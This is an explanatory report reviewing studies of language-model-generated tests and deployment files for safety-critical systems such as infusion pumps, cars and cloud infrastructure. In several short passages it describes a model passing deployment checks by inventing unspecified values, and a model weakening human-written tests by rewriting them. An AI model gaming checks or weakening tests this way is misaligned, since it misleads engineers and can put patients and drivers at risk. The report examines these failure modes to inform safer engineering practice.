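Bekmyradov suggests that the models had learned LevelDB's tests during training. One of those tests exercises almost the whole library and kills nearly 99% of the mutants on its own. A model that reproduces something like it will score very well without working out what to check.

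The LevelDB scores are also less impressive than they look. Qwen3-Coder's tests killed every mutant but executed only 63% of the lines. A test cannot kill a mutant in code it never runs, so the counted mutants must all have been in the 63% that ran.

Training data may not explain the whole gap. The HANA component has about 71,000 lines, compared with 21,000 for LevelDB, and depends on many other parts of a huge system. Gemini 2.5 Pro never compiled tests for most of the HANA source files, and tests that don't compile can't detect faults. GPT-5's result is harder to explain that way, because 98% of its files compiled with headers and it still scored only 25.1%. An experiment that varied only the models' familiarity with the code would separate these causes, for instance by testing them on an open-source project released after their training.

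Models did better when they extended human-written tests, but only slightly. Bekmyradov removed about 90% of the HANA component's tests and asked each model to add to the remainder. GPT-5 raised the mutation score from 34.5% to 39.5%, still well below the complete human suite's score. Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered it to 32.7%, partly because it rewrote some existing tests. A manufacturer should therefore store generated tests separately from those its engineers wrote, so that a model can't weaken a good test while adding new ones.

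For a pump manufacturer, the HANA figures are probably a better guide than results from popular open-source projects. Including the header files raised every model's score, which suggests an easy way to improve results. Some HANA files had too many headers to fit in the prompt, but this should happen less often with a small device's software.

### MC/DC tests for medical devices

The rules of MC/DC are precise, but many developers find them difficult. In *Leveraging AI for MC/DC Unit Test Case Generation in Safety-Critical Systems*, a paper for a medical-device conference, Dorin (2026) tested whether language models could write MC/DC tests, first for common logical expressions and then for more complex decisions. The test suites the models wrote from simple prompts had deficiencies, and the models struggled with unconventional code, which can lead to incorrect MC/DC coverage. Dorin also warns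 that people tend to mistake a model's confidence for correctness.

To see how unusual code could cause trouble, consider the pump's rule in a form that a C programmer might use to save space:

```
motor = door_closed * (rate_in_range + override > 0);
```

In C, true is 1 and false is 0, so this line behaves exactly like the original rule. But it has no `and` or `or`, so a model that relies on those operators to identify the conditions may miss all three.

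A wrong suite can look convincing even for the ordinary version. Suppose a model proposes the tests TTF, FTF, TFF and FFT, where the letters again stand for door closed, rate in range and override. The suite has the expected four tests and covers both outcomes, but no pair shows the override changing the outcome, because the only test that uses the override has the door open. If a programmer deleted `or override`, all four tests would still pass. Replacing FFT with TFT corrects the suite.

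A short program can catch this mistake by checking that the suite contains a suitable pair for each condition. Choosing the combinations often requires no language model either. Lee's algorithm achieves full unique-cause MC/DC with the fewest possible tests for any expression in which each condition appears only once. According to *EQ-Robin* (2025), such expressions make up 99.7% of the conditionals in large avionics systems.

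Dorin reaches a compatible conclusion and recommends combining generative AI with traditional analysis tools and human supervision. A model could then do work that the algorithm does not, such as writing the C code that puts the pump into state TFT.

### Safety requirements and sensor failures

Fault injection tests whether a system stays safe when one of its parts fails. In a car, engineers might distort the signal from the speed sensor and check whether the cruise control still keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. They simulate hardware or communication failures to find software that responds to them dangerously. ISO 26262, the automotive safety standard, recommends fault injection.

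Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch (2025), in *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection*, used models to choose which part should fail. Their data contained 134 safety requirements. One requires the vehicle to stay at least five metres behind the vehicle ahead if the speed data are uncertain. A model first classifies each requirement as about sensors or actuators (the parts that move something, such as the brakes). For a sensor requirement, it then chooses one or two sensors from a list of five.

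GPT-4o had the best score on both tasks, with an F1 score of 88% for classification and 97.5% for choosing sensors one requirement at a time. F1 combines two measures. For a given sensor, precision is the share of the model's choices of that sensor that were right, and recall is the share of requirements involving that sensor for which the model chose it:

```
F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)
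```

Abboush and colleagues averaged the score over the possible categories. A score of 97.5% therefore means that the model's choices nearly always matched the labels in the data, not that the test cases found 97.5% of the faults. Choosing the speed sensor for a requirement about speed data also mostly requires careful reading.

A complete test case needs more than a location. Engineers must also decide when the sensor fails and in what way. If *h*(*t*) is the true signal at time *t*, some of the possible failures are:

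```
gain:      f(t) = g · h(t)
offset:    f(t) = h(t) + b
stuck-at:  f(t) = b
delay:     f(t) = h(t − τ)
```

The model outputs only the location, and the test engineer chooses the time. Whether the car keeps its five-metre distance may depend on that choice. For example, a speed reading stuck at 50 km/h is harmless while the car is driving at 50 km/h, but may be dangerous when the traffic ahead brakes.

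The researchers ran the generated test cases on a hardware-in-the-loop bench, where a real control unit drives a simulated car. This avoids several problems with testing on a PC, because the unit runs its own compiled software in real time. They compared a run containing the failure with a normal run and checked whether the car still met its requirement. The paper's main results are the two F1 scores, not a count of the requirements the car violated.

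In aerospace, *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT 4.0 turned written requirements for nine flight-control and monitoring components into assertions for a verification tool to check. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, could not do any of the tasks. The prompts included the C code as well as the requirement, so some assertions may only restate what the code does.

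### A cruise control that a model wrote

In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model small enough to run on a carmaker's own computers, to write adaptive cruise control software in C++. Each draft had to contain the right function, compile, pass a check against coding rules and pass unit tests. Kirchner and Knoll do not say that a model wrote the tests, so their results are evidence about testing model-written code, not about generated tests.

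In three runs, the model needed an average of 16.3 attempts to pass every check. Unit testing took 8 of them, more than any other check. These tests rejected faulty drafts, but a fault that the model introduces and removes minutes later is different from one in software that people use. Kirchner and Knoll withheld the details of failed tests so that the model could not tailor its code to those tests.

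The finished programs then drove a simulated car behind another whose behaviour varied at random. All three programs kept a distance of about 10 metres and stayed within the acceleration limit of 5 m/s². Kirchner and Knoll report that they met the requirements, one of which was a minimum distance that depends on speed:

```
minimum distance = max(c_min, τ_min · v)
```

Here *c*_min is a fixed distance, τ_min is a minimum time gap and *v* is the car's speed. If the time gap were one second, 10 metres would be enough only up to 36 km/h. The published plots show distance and acceleration but not speed, so readers cannot use them to check the rule. A test for this system needs an oracle that calculates the required distance from the current speed, because one that expects about 10 metres would pass a car that follows dangerously close on a motorway.

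### What the studies measured

The table gives GPT-4o's results for Autoware and GPT-5's results with headers for SAP HANA. A dash means the measure is not among the study's main results.

| Study and system | Tests that compile or run | Code covered | Mutants killed | Real faults found by generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Autoware | 27% of files compile, 33% with more context | 11% of lines, 23% with more context | – | – |
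| Bach and colleagues, AMD firmware | 73 of 76 functions | 74% of lines, 99% with feedback on a subset | – | – |
| Harnot and colleagues, Hydac | 84.5% of tests run | Up to 67% of lines | – | – |
| Bekmyradov, SAP HANA | 98% of files compile | 61% of lines | 25% | – |
| Kabir and colleagues, industrial controllers | – | – | Accuracy of predictions only | – |
| Dorin, MC/DC for medical devices | – | MC/DC, sometimes incorrect | – | – |
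| Abboush and colleagues, car sensors | Cases run on a test bench | – | – | – |
| Kirchner and Knoll, cruise control | Model wrote the program | – | – | – |

None of the eight studies reaches the last column. Some generated tests may have found real faults that nobody noticed, because a test can fail when the software is wrong. About 30% of the test cases that GPT-4o-mini wrote for Autoware compiled but failed, mostly on assertions, and Wang and colleagues attributed this to the model's poor understanding of what the functions should do. About 15% of the tests at Hydac did not run successfully. Bekmyradov discarded every failing test before measuring the rest, and acknowledges that some of the discarded tests may have detected real faults.

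## Deployment specifications: from valid files to correct systems

Correct software can still hurt a patient if it runs on the wrong processor or with the wrong settings. The deployment specification, the file that determines both, can pass or fail at five levels:

1. The file parses, so its punctuation and indentation are in order.
2. The deployment tool accepts it. Every field exists, every value has the right type, and the tool can work out a plan.
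3. The system deploys, and all its programs start.
4. The system does what its designers asked for.
5. The system is secure against attackers and safe for the people who depend on it.

Software can check the first three levels without information about the system's purpose. Checking that the system does what was asked takes a requirement, and checking that it is secure and safe takes a list of threats and hazards.

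### A valid file that puts the monitor in the wrong place

Suppose an infusion pump has two processor boards. A controller program runs the motor, and a monitor program cuts the motor's power if the controller freezes or pumps too fast. The requirement is that the two programs run on different boards, so that the failure of one board cannot disable both. A language model writes this file:

```
- software: pump-controller 4.2.1
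  runs_on: board-a
  memory_limit: 64 MB
  permissions: [motor-control]
- software: pump-monitor 1.3.0
  runs_on: board-a
  memory_limit: 16 MB
  permissions: [motor-power]
```

The file parses, and the tool accepts it because board A exists and has 128 MB of memory, while the programs need 80 MB. Both programs start. The monitor also passes a reasonable test, in which the tester makes the controller run the motor too fast and the monitor cuts the power. But if board A freezes while the motor is turning, the monitor freezes too, and the pump keeps delivering the drug.

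A tester could find this fault by freezing board A during an infusion. A simple rule would also find it:

```
runs_on(pump-monitor) ≠ runs_on(pump-controller)
```

A program can apply this rule instantly, but someone first has to write it from the requirement. Moving the monitor to board B satisfies the rule, but the pump could still be unsafe if both boards depend on one clock chip, or insecure if anyone on the hospital network can replace the file.

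### Does the tool accept the file?

Most research on generated deployment specifications is about cloud computing, where engineers write a file describing the servers, storage and networks they want, and a tool creates them. None of the benchmarks covers safety-critical systems, but they show that a valid file can be far from correct.

Kon and colleagues released an early benchmark, IaC-Eval, in 2024. It has 458 tasks for Terraform, a widely used deployment tool. Without deploying anything, it checks whether Terraform can plan the deployment, then compares the result with rules that describe what the user wanted. GPT-4 solved 19.36% of the tasks at the first attempt.

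That score is now hard to interpret because the benchmark itself had faults. Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, ran IaC-Eval's reference solutions, the files meant to be correct. Only 89% passed initialisation, in which Terraform fetches the plug-ins it needs, and only 59% passed planning. The researchers had to correct syntax errors, references to missing files and outdated settings. Outdated settings are a particular problem for deployment files because a cloud provider can make a valid file invalid by changing its service.

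For 117 tasks, the researchers also corrected rules that contained errors or were too strict. Rules that are too strict reject correct answers, so the original score may have been too low.

On the corrected benchmark, GPT-4o produced a file that passed the technical checks for 37.1% of tasks, and a file that also met the user's request for 27.1% of tasks. The failed files produced 774 errors, of which 94.5% were violations of the cloud provider's schema, the list of permitted fields and values. The most common error was using a setting that the resource does not have (326 cases).

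Models can look up permitted settings, so Nekrasov and colleagues gave the model structured information about each resource. The share of files that passed the technical checks rose to 75.3%, and overall success rose to 62.6% according to the paper's summary, or 60.4% according to its introduction. These figures imply that about 13% to 15% of the files were valid but did the wrong thing, up from 10%. The added information removed many errors that Terraform would have reported anyway, but not the ones it cannot detect.

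A high score on technical checks can be misleading. In *Context-Instrumental Data Distillation for Kubernetes Manifest Generation*, Kozachok, Bakaev and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, to write files for Kubernetes, which runs software on clusters of computers. They checked each file's format, its schema, a few links between objects and a minimal set of security rules, and 183 of 200 files (91.5%) passed every check. But they never submitted the files to a Kubernetes server, and none of the checks compared a file with the request, so a valid file for the wrong application would have passed. The test tasks also came from the same generator as the training tasks, so real requests may be harder.

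### Does the system deploy?

*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether generated files could create a running system. Its benchmark has 153 tasks for CloudFormation, Amazon's deployment tool, each with a reference file that the researchers had successfully deployed.

Files written by people often fail this test too. The researchers started with 850 public files of manageable length. Of these, 465 passed a syntax check, and 200 remained after trial deployments in an empty Amazon account. Some of the rejected files depended on other files, or on networks and values that existed only in their authors' accounts.

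Their system, IaCGen, lets a model learn from failed deployments:

1. The model writes a file from a description in English.
2. One program checks the format, and another checks the file against CloudFormation's rules.
3. Amazon's service tries to create everything in the file.
4. If a check fails, the model learns only which one failed. After two attempts to repair the file it also receives the full error message, and it can then try four more times.
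5. The process stops when the file deploys or the attempts run out.

The table shows the results for six models, all well behind the leading ones of late 2026.

| Model | Deploys at first attempt | Deploys within 15 attempts | Has everything requested | Passes every relevant security check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 55.2% | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 72.1% | 23.5% | 7.4% |
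| Claude 3.5 | 30.2% | 95.5% | 25.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude 3.7 | 26.8% | 92.8% | 31.4% | 10.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.9% | 71.9% | 23.5% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 61.4% | 25.5% | 11.5% |

Trial deployment found many faults that the earlier checks missed, since 42.7% of the files with correct syntax failed to deploy. The error messages also helped the models, raising their average success rate from about 25% to 75%.

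When an engineer gave further advice, every model exceeded 90% and the two Claude models reached 98%. But the engineer could consult the reference file, so a team working on a new system should not expect the same result.

### Does it do what was asked?

A cloud engineer listed the required resources and settings for 51 of the tasks to measure whether the files matched the request. On average, 58.8% of the files had all the required resources, 40.5% had all the required settings, and 25.2% had both. Far more of Claude 3.5's files deployed than DeepSeek-V3's, but the two models scored the same on matching the request.

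The 25.2% may understate how well the models did. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions of cloud systems are often ambiguous, and a model cannot know about a setting that only the engineer's list contains. They also scored only the last version of each file, so it is unclear whether the repairs brought the files closer to the request or further from it.

The repairs could do either, because a deployment error shows only that something prevents the system from starting. The most common error, 14.7% of the total, was a missing value. In some cases the model had left a value blank for the user to fill in, such as an email address that the request did not contain. IaCGen treats a blank as a failure, and the model can make the file deploy by inventing a value.

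For an infusion pump, leaving an unspecified setting blank is safer than guessing it. If the request does not give the maximum rate and the model leaves it out, the file fails to deploy and somebody has to look up the rate. If the model fills in 2500 where the limit should be 250, the error message disappears and the file deploys with the wrong limit. A manufacturer that uses this kind of feedback should therefore mark the settings that a model must not invent.

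The original deployment files for a system also contain decisions that nobody can recover from its code. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (Grynets, Fursov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on three applications, each with several connected parts, such as a website, a database and a program between them. The researchers removed the deployment files and asked GPT Codex 5.3 to write new ones from the remaining code. They then started the generated systems and sent a request through all the connected parts. In one application, they cast a vote on one web page and checked that it appeared in the results on another.

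All three systems worked, although one first needed a newer version of Rust. The model identified every required service, port and dependency. It also inferred from a password file how one application passed its database password to the programs that needed it.

The new files differed from the developers' originals mainly in which connections they allowed. In each of the three systems, the model put all the services on one network, so every service could reach every other one. In both applications with an internal program that outsiders should not reach, it opened that program's port to the host computer. Neither change affected the test, because an unnecessary connection does not stop a vote from being counted.

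Grynets and colleagues explain that code can show that service A connects to service B, but usually cannot show that A must never reach service C. The separation of the pump's monitor and controller is the same kind of requirement, because nothing in either program's code shows that they must run on different boards. The researchers propose that people write down only what a model cannot reliably work out:

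```
S_min = S_required − S_reliably_inferred
```

For the pump, this minimal specification would list the separate boards, the maximum rate and the devices that may connect, and the model could work out the rest from the code. The idea is sensible, but Grynets and colleagues did not test whether adding such a specification corrects the generated files. Three applications are also too few to show what models can reliably infer.

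### Is it as secure as what people write?

Zhang and colleagues ran the security scanner Checkov on the files that deployed. The files passed 75.3% of the checks on average, but only 8.4% of the files passed every applicable check. These figures do not show whether models are worse than engineers, whose files also produce warnings.

*Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) added the missing comparison with files written by people. Twelve model configurations, including versions of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote files for 100 tasks. Shaw ran three scanners on the 1,196 resulting files and on 634 human-written files, then divided the number of warnings in each file by the number of resources in it.

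Small files have more warnings per resource than large ones, whether people or models write them. In the human files, the rate fell from 4.51 in files with one resource to 1.10 in those with twenty or more. Shaw therefore compared files of similar size, and the files from every configuration had between 3.21 and 3.87 times as many warnings per resource as the human files. The ratio was 4.9 for files with one resource, 1.8 to 2.4 for those with two to twenty, and 1.4 for larger ones, where the difference was not statistically significant.

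The overall ratio is probably too high. It depends heavily on the single-resource files, since no other group has a ratio above 2.4. The program that counted resources missed many of them in the generated CloudFormation and Kubernetes files, as Shaw acknowledges when comparing the formats. If the program counts five resources as one, it puts the file in the single-resource group with five times its true rate of warnings. At most 836 of the 999 generated files in the comparison with people were in Terraform, the format that the program counted most reliably.

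Among Terraform files alone, the generated ones averaged 4.60 warnings per resource, 1.7 times the average of 2.75 for those written by people. The generated files were about ten times larger, and larger files normally have fewer warnings per resource, so the ratio would probably be higher if it were adjusted for size.

The prompts had also asked for many of the settings that triggered warnings. Shaw classified 52 of the 100 tasks as requesting an insecure setting, such as a server that accepts remote logins from the internet. Without those tasks, every configuration still produced at least 2.4 times as many warnings per resource as people did. Only 15 tasks left security entirely to the model, too few to show how secure its files are when the prompt doesn't mention it.

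Even for the leading models in the study, only 27% to 35% of the files passed the schema checks. Most of the files Shaw scanned would therefore have needed repairs before deployment, and those repairs could add or remove security problems.

The evidence suggests that people write more secure deployment files than models do, though it is uncertain by how much. A security scanner covers only half of the fifth level. It can flag an open port on a pump, but it has no rule against a monitor on the wrong board or a rate limit of 2500. None of these benchmarks measures whether a generated file is safe.

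### Models and rules for vehicles

A car contains many small computers, each connected to some of its sensors, motors and brakes. Engineers have to decide which computer runs each function, how the computers communicate and how often each function runs. *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025) reports that tools that use language models often create a formal model of the system before they write any code, so that other software can check the design early. Human experts still review the results.

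Petrovic, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI for Automotive Software Development*, describe a process that runs from requirements to a vehicle on a test bench. Language models write a description of the vehicle's hardware and software, rules it must satisfy, test scenarios for a driving simulator and C++ code for the vehicle's controller. The paper reports that the process cuts some work on automatic emergency braking from hours or days to around a minute, but it gives no figures on faults.

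*LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same Munich researchers, deals more directly with how a vehicle's parts connect. An engineer describes the connections in English, and a language model turns that description into a formal one. A model also turns written security guidelines into rules, and an ordinary program checks the formal description against them. The paper's example rules limit steering commands to 15 degrees either way and the target speed to 30 km/h, and require messages between two of the computers to travel over Ethernet.

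The same method could check the pump's rate limit and the placement of its monitor. But the paper does not measure how often the generated descriptions and rules are right. If a model misreads a guideline the same way when writing both the description and the rule, the check will pass.

The experiment in the 2026 paper instead uses three versions of a braking program, each with a planted flaw. In the first, the car accelerates when it detects a pedestrian. In the second, it brakes only when a laser sensor detects a pedestrian, although the car has only a camera. In the third, it brakes before it has detected anyone. A language model reads the code and lists its events in order, and a separate program checks that order against rules such as "brake after camera detection".

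For the three flaws, GPT-5 led to the right result in 9, 9 and 10 of ten runs, and Llama 3.3 70B in 7, 8 and 8. The missing laser sensor is a real deployment fault, because the same code may be correct for a different car. But Petrovic and colleagues knew the flaws when they chose the rules, and they do not report how often the method flags correct programs.

*LLM-Based Approach for Enhancing Maintainability of Automotive Architectures* (2025) comes closer to generating a deployment file. When engineers add a device to a vehicle, a language model updates the system's description, and after a check, the model writes the commands that install the device's driver and start its software. The generated commands scored 9 out of 10 for correctness. The score does not distinguish commands that fail to start the software, which are easy to notice, from commands that start it with the wrong sensor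 data, which may not be.

### Timing in AUTOSAR files

Many carmakers describe their software in AUTOSAR, an industry standard with its own XML file format. Part of such a file sets how often a function runs. Suppose a cruise control must check the distance to the car ahead every 10 milliseconds. A simplified entry, with the period in seconds, could look like this:

```
<TIMING-EVENT>
  <SHORT-NAME>CheckDistance</SHORT-NAME>
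  <START-ON-EVENT-REF>/CruiseControl/CheckDistance</START-ON-EVENT-REF>
  <PERIOD>0.02</PERIOD>
</TIMING-EVENT>
```

The structure is right and the function exists, but the period is 20 milliseconds instead of 10. At motorway speed, the car travels about 30 centimetres further between checks, and any calculation that assumes a 10-millisecond step will get the speed difference wrong.

*Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to prevent this kind of mistake. People write each task as a structured list of objects and values. A language model, GPT-5.6-luna, proposes the file's content, and the system restricts its output to the permitted structure. An ordinary program then fills in the values set by the task and writes the XML. Checkers compare the file with the AUTOSAR schema, a set of domain rules and the original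 task.

Comparing the file with the original task matters most. If the model's own plan contains the wrong value, 20 milliseconds, a checker that compares the file only with the plan will accept it. Comparing with the original task also guards against bad repairs, such as deleting a faulty timing event, which would remove the error but prevent the function from ever running.

The researchers ran 20 tasks three times each, and all 60 results passed, with 255 valid files. Much of this success came from the ordinary program, which applied 1,734 of the tasks' requirements and made 527 further corrections across 49 of the 60 runs. The result is still useful to a manufacturer because it shows a good way to divide the work between a program and a language model. If a requirement already gives the pump's maximum rate as 250, for example, the program can copy that number into the file.

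The system used the same task list to generate the files and to decide whether to accept them, so a wrong task period in the list would pass every check. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this reuse could introduce a shared bias.

The system also corrected all 100 deliberately planted faults, such as missing values and elements in the wrong order, within one round of repair. The checkers could recognize these faults, so the result does not show how the system would handle unexpected ones.

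Results were much worse when the requirements affected each other. In a separate experiment, the model had to configure railway layouts in which a change to one signal or route could break a rule elsewhere. At first, 23 of 72 attempts succeeded. Asking the model to review its own work raised the number of successes to 29, and giving it the checkers' findings raised the number to 51. In 16 of the remaining failures, the system rejected the model's repair because the repair broke something that had worked.

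A correct period in the file does not guarantee correct timing either. If the distance check takes 12 milliseconds on the car's processor, it cannot finish every 10 milliseconds, even if the file specifies that period. Detecting this problem requires measuring or analysing the timing on that processor. Ma and colleagues did not test how the software behaves after deployment.

None of these vehicle studies includes a count of the deployment faults that generated files caused or prevented in real vehicles. Ma and colleagues also did not ask the model to decide which computer should run which function, the decision that was wrong in the pump's file. In these studies, models and ordinary programs together could produce valid AUTOSAR files for well-specified tasks, but it is unknown whether using such files would make vehicles safer.

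### The CrowdStrike outage

People also write configuration files that pass every check and then fail. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike published a root-cause analysis the following month.

CrowdStrike's program runs deep inside Windows and watches for signs of an attack. The company regularly sends it small configuration files that describe what to look for. One kind of file had 21 fields, each to be compared with a value from the computer, but the program supplied only 20 values:

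```
values from the program:     1, 2, 3, ... 20
field 21 in earlier files:   match anything
field 21 on 19 July:         match a particular value
```

The earlier files worked because they specified "match anything" for the twenty-first value, so the program never read it. The file of 19 July required a comparison with that value, so the program read past the end of the list. Because the program ran inside the Windows kernel, the whole computer crashed.

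Several checks could have caught the mismatch. CrowdStrike had tested this kind of file, but with "match anything" in the last field. A separate program, the validator, checked the new file before release but found no errors because it was written to expect that 21 values would be available. Nobody ran the new file through the program that would read it, and CrowdStrike sent the file to customers without trying it on a small group first.

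CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers could not stay running long enough to receive the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. The company has since made the program check the length of the list, extended its tests to cover particular values in every field, and started releasing such files in stages.

No language model was involved, but a team that uses one to generate both its files and its validators could make the same mistake. Suppose the validator for the pump's settings treats the air sensor's timeout as milliseconds, while the controller treats it as seconds. A value of 200 passes the validator, and the pump then waits more than three minutes before it reacts to a sensor that has stopped sending data. The manufacturer could find this fault by loading the file into a real pump, disconnecting the sensor and timing how long the motor takes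 to stop.
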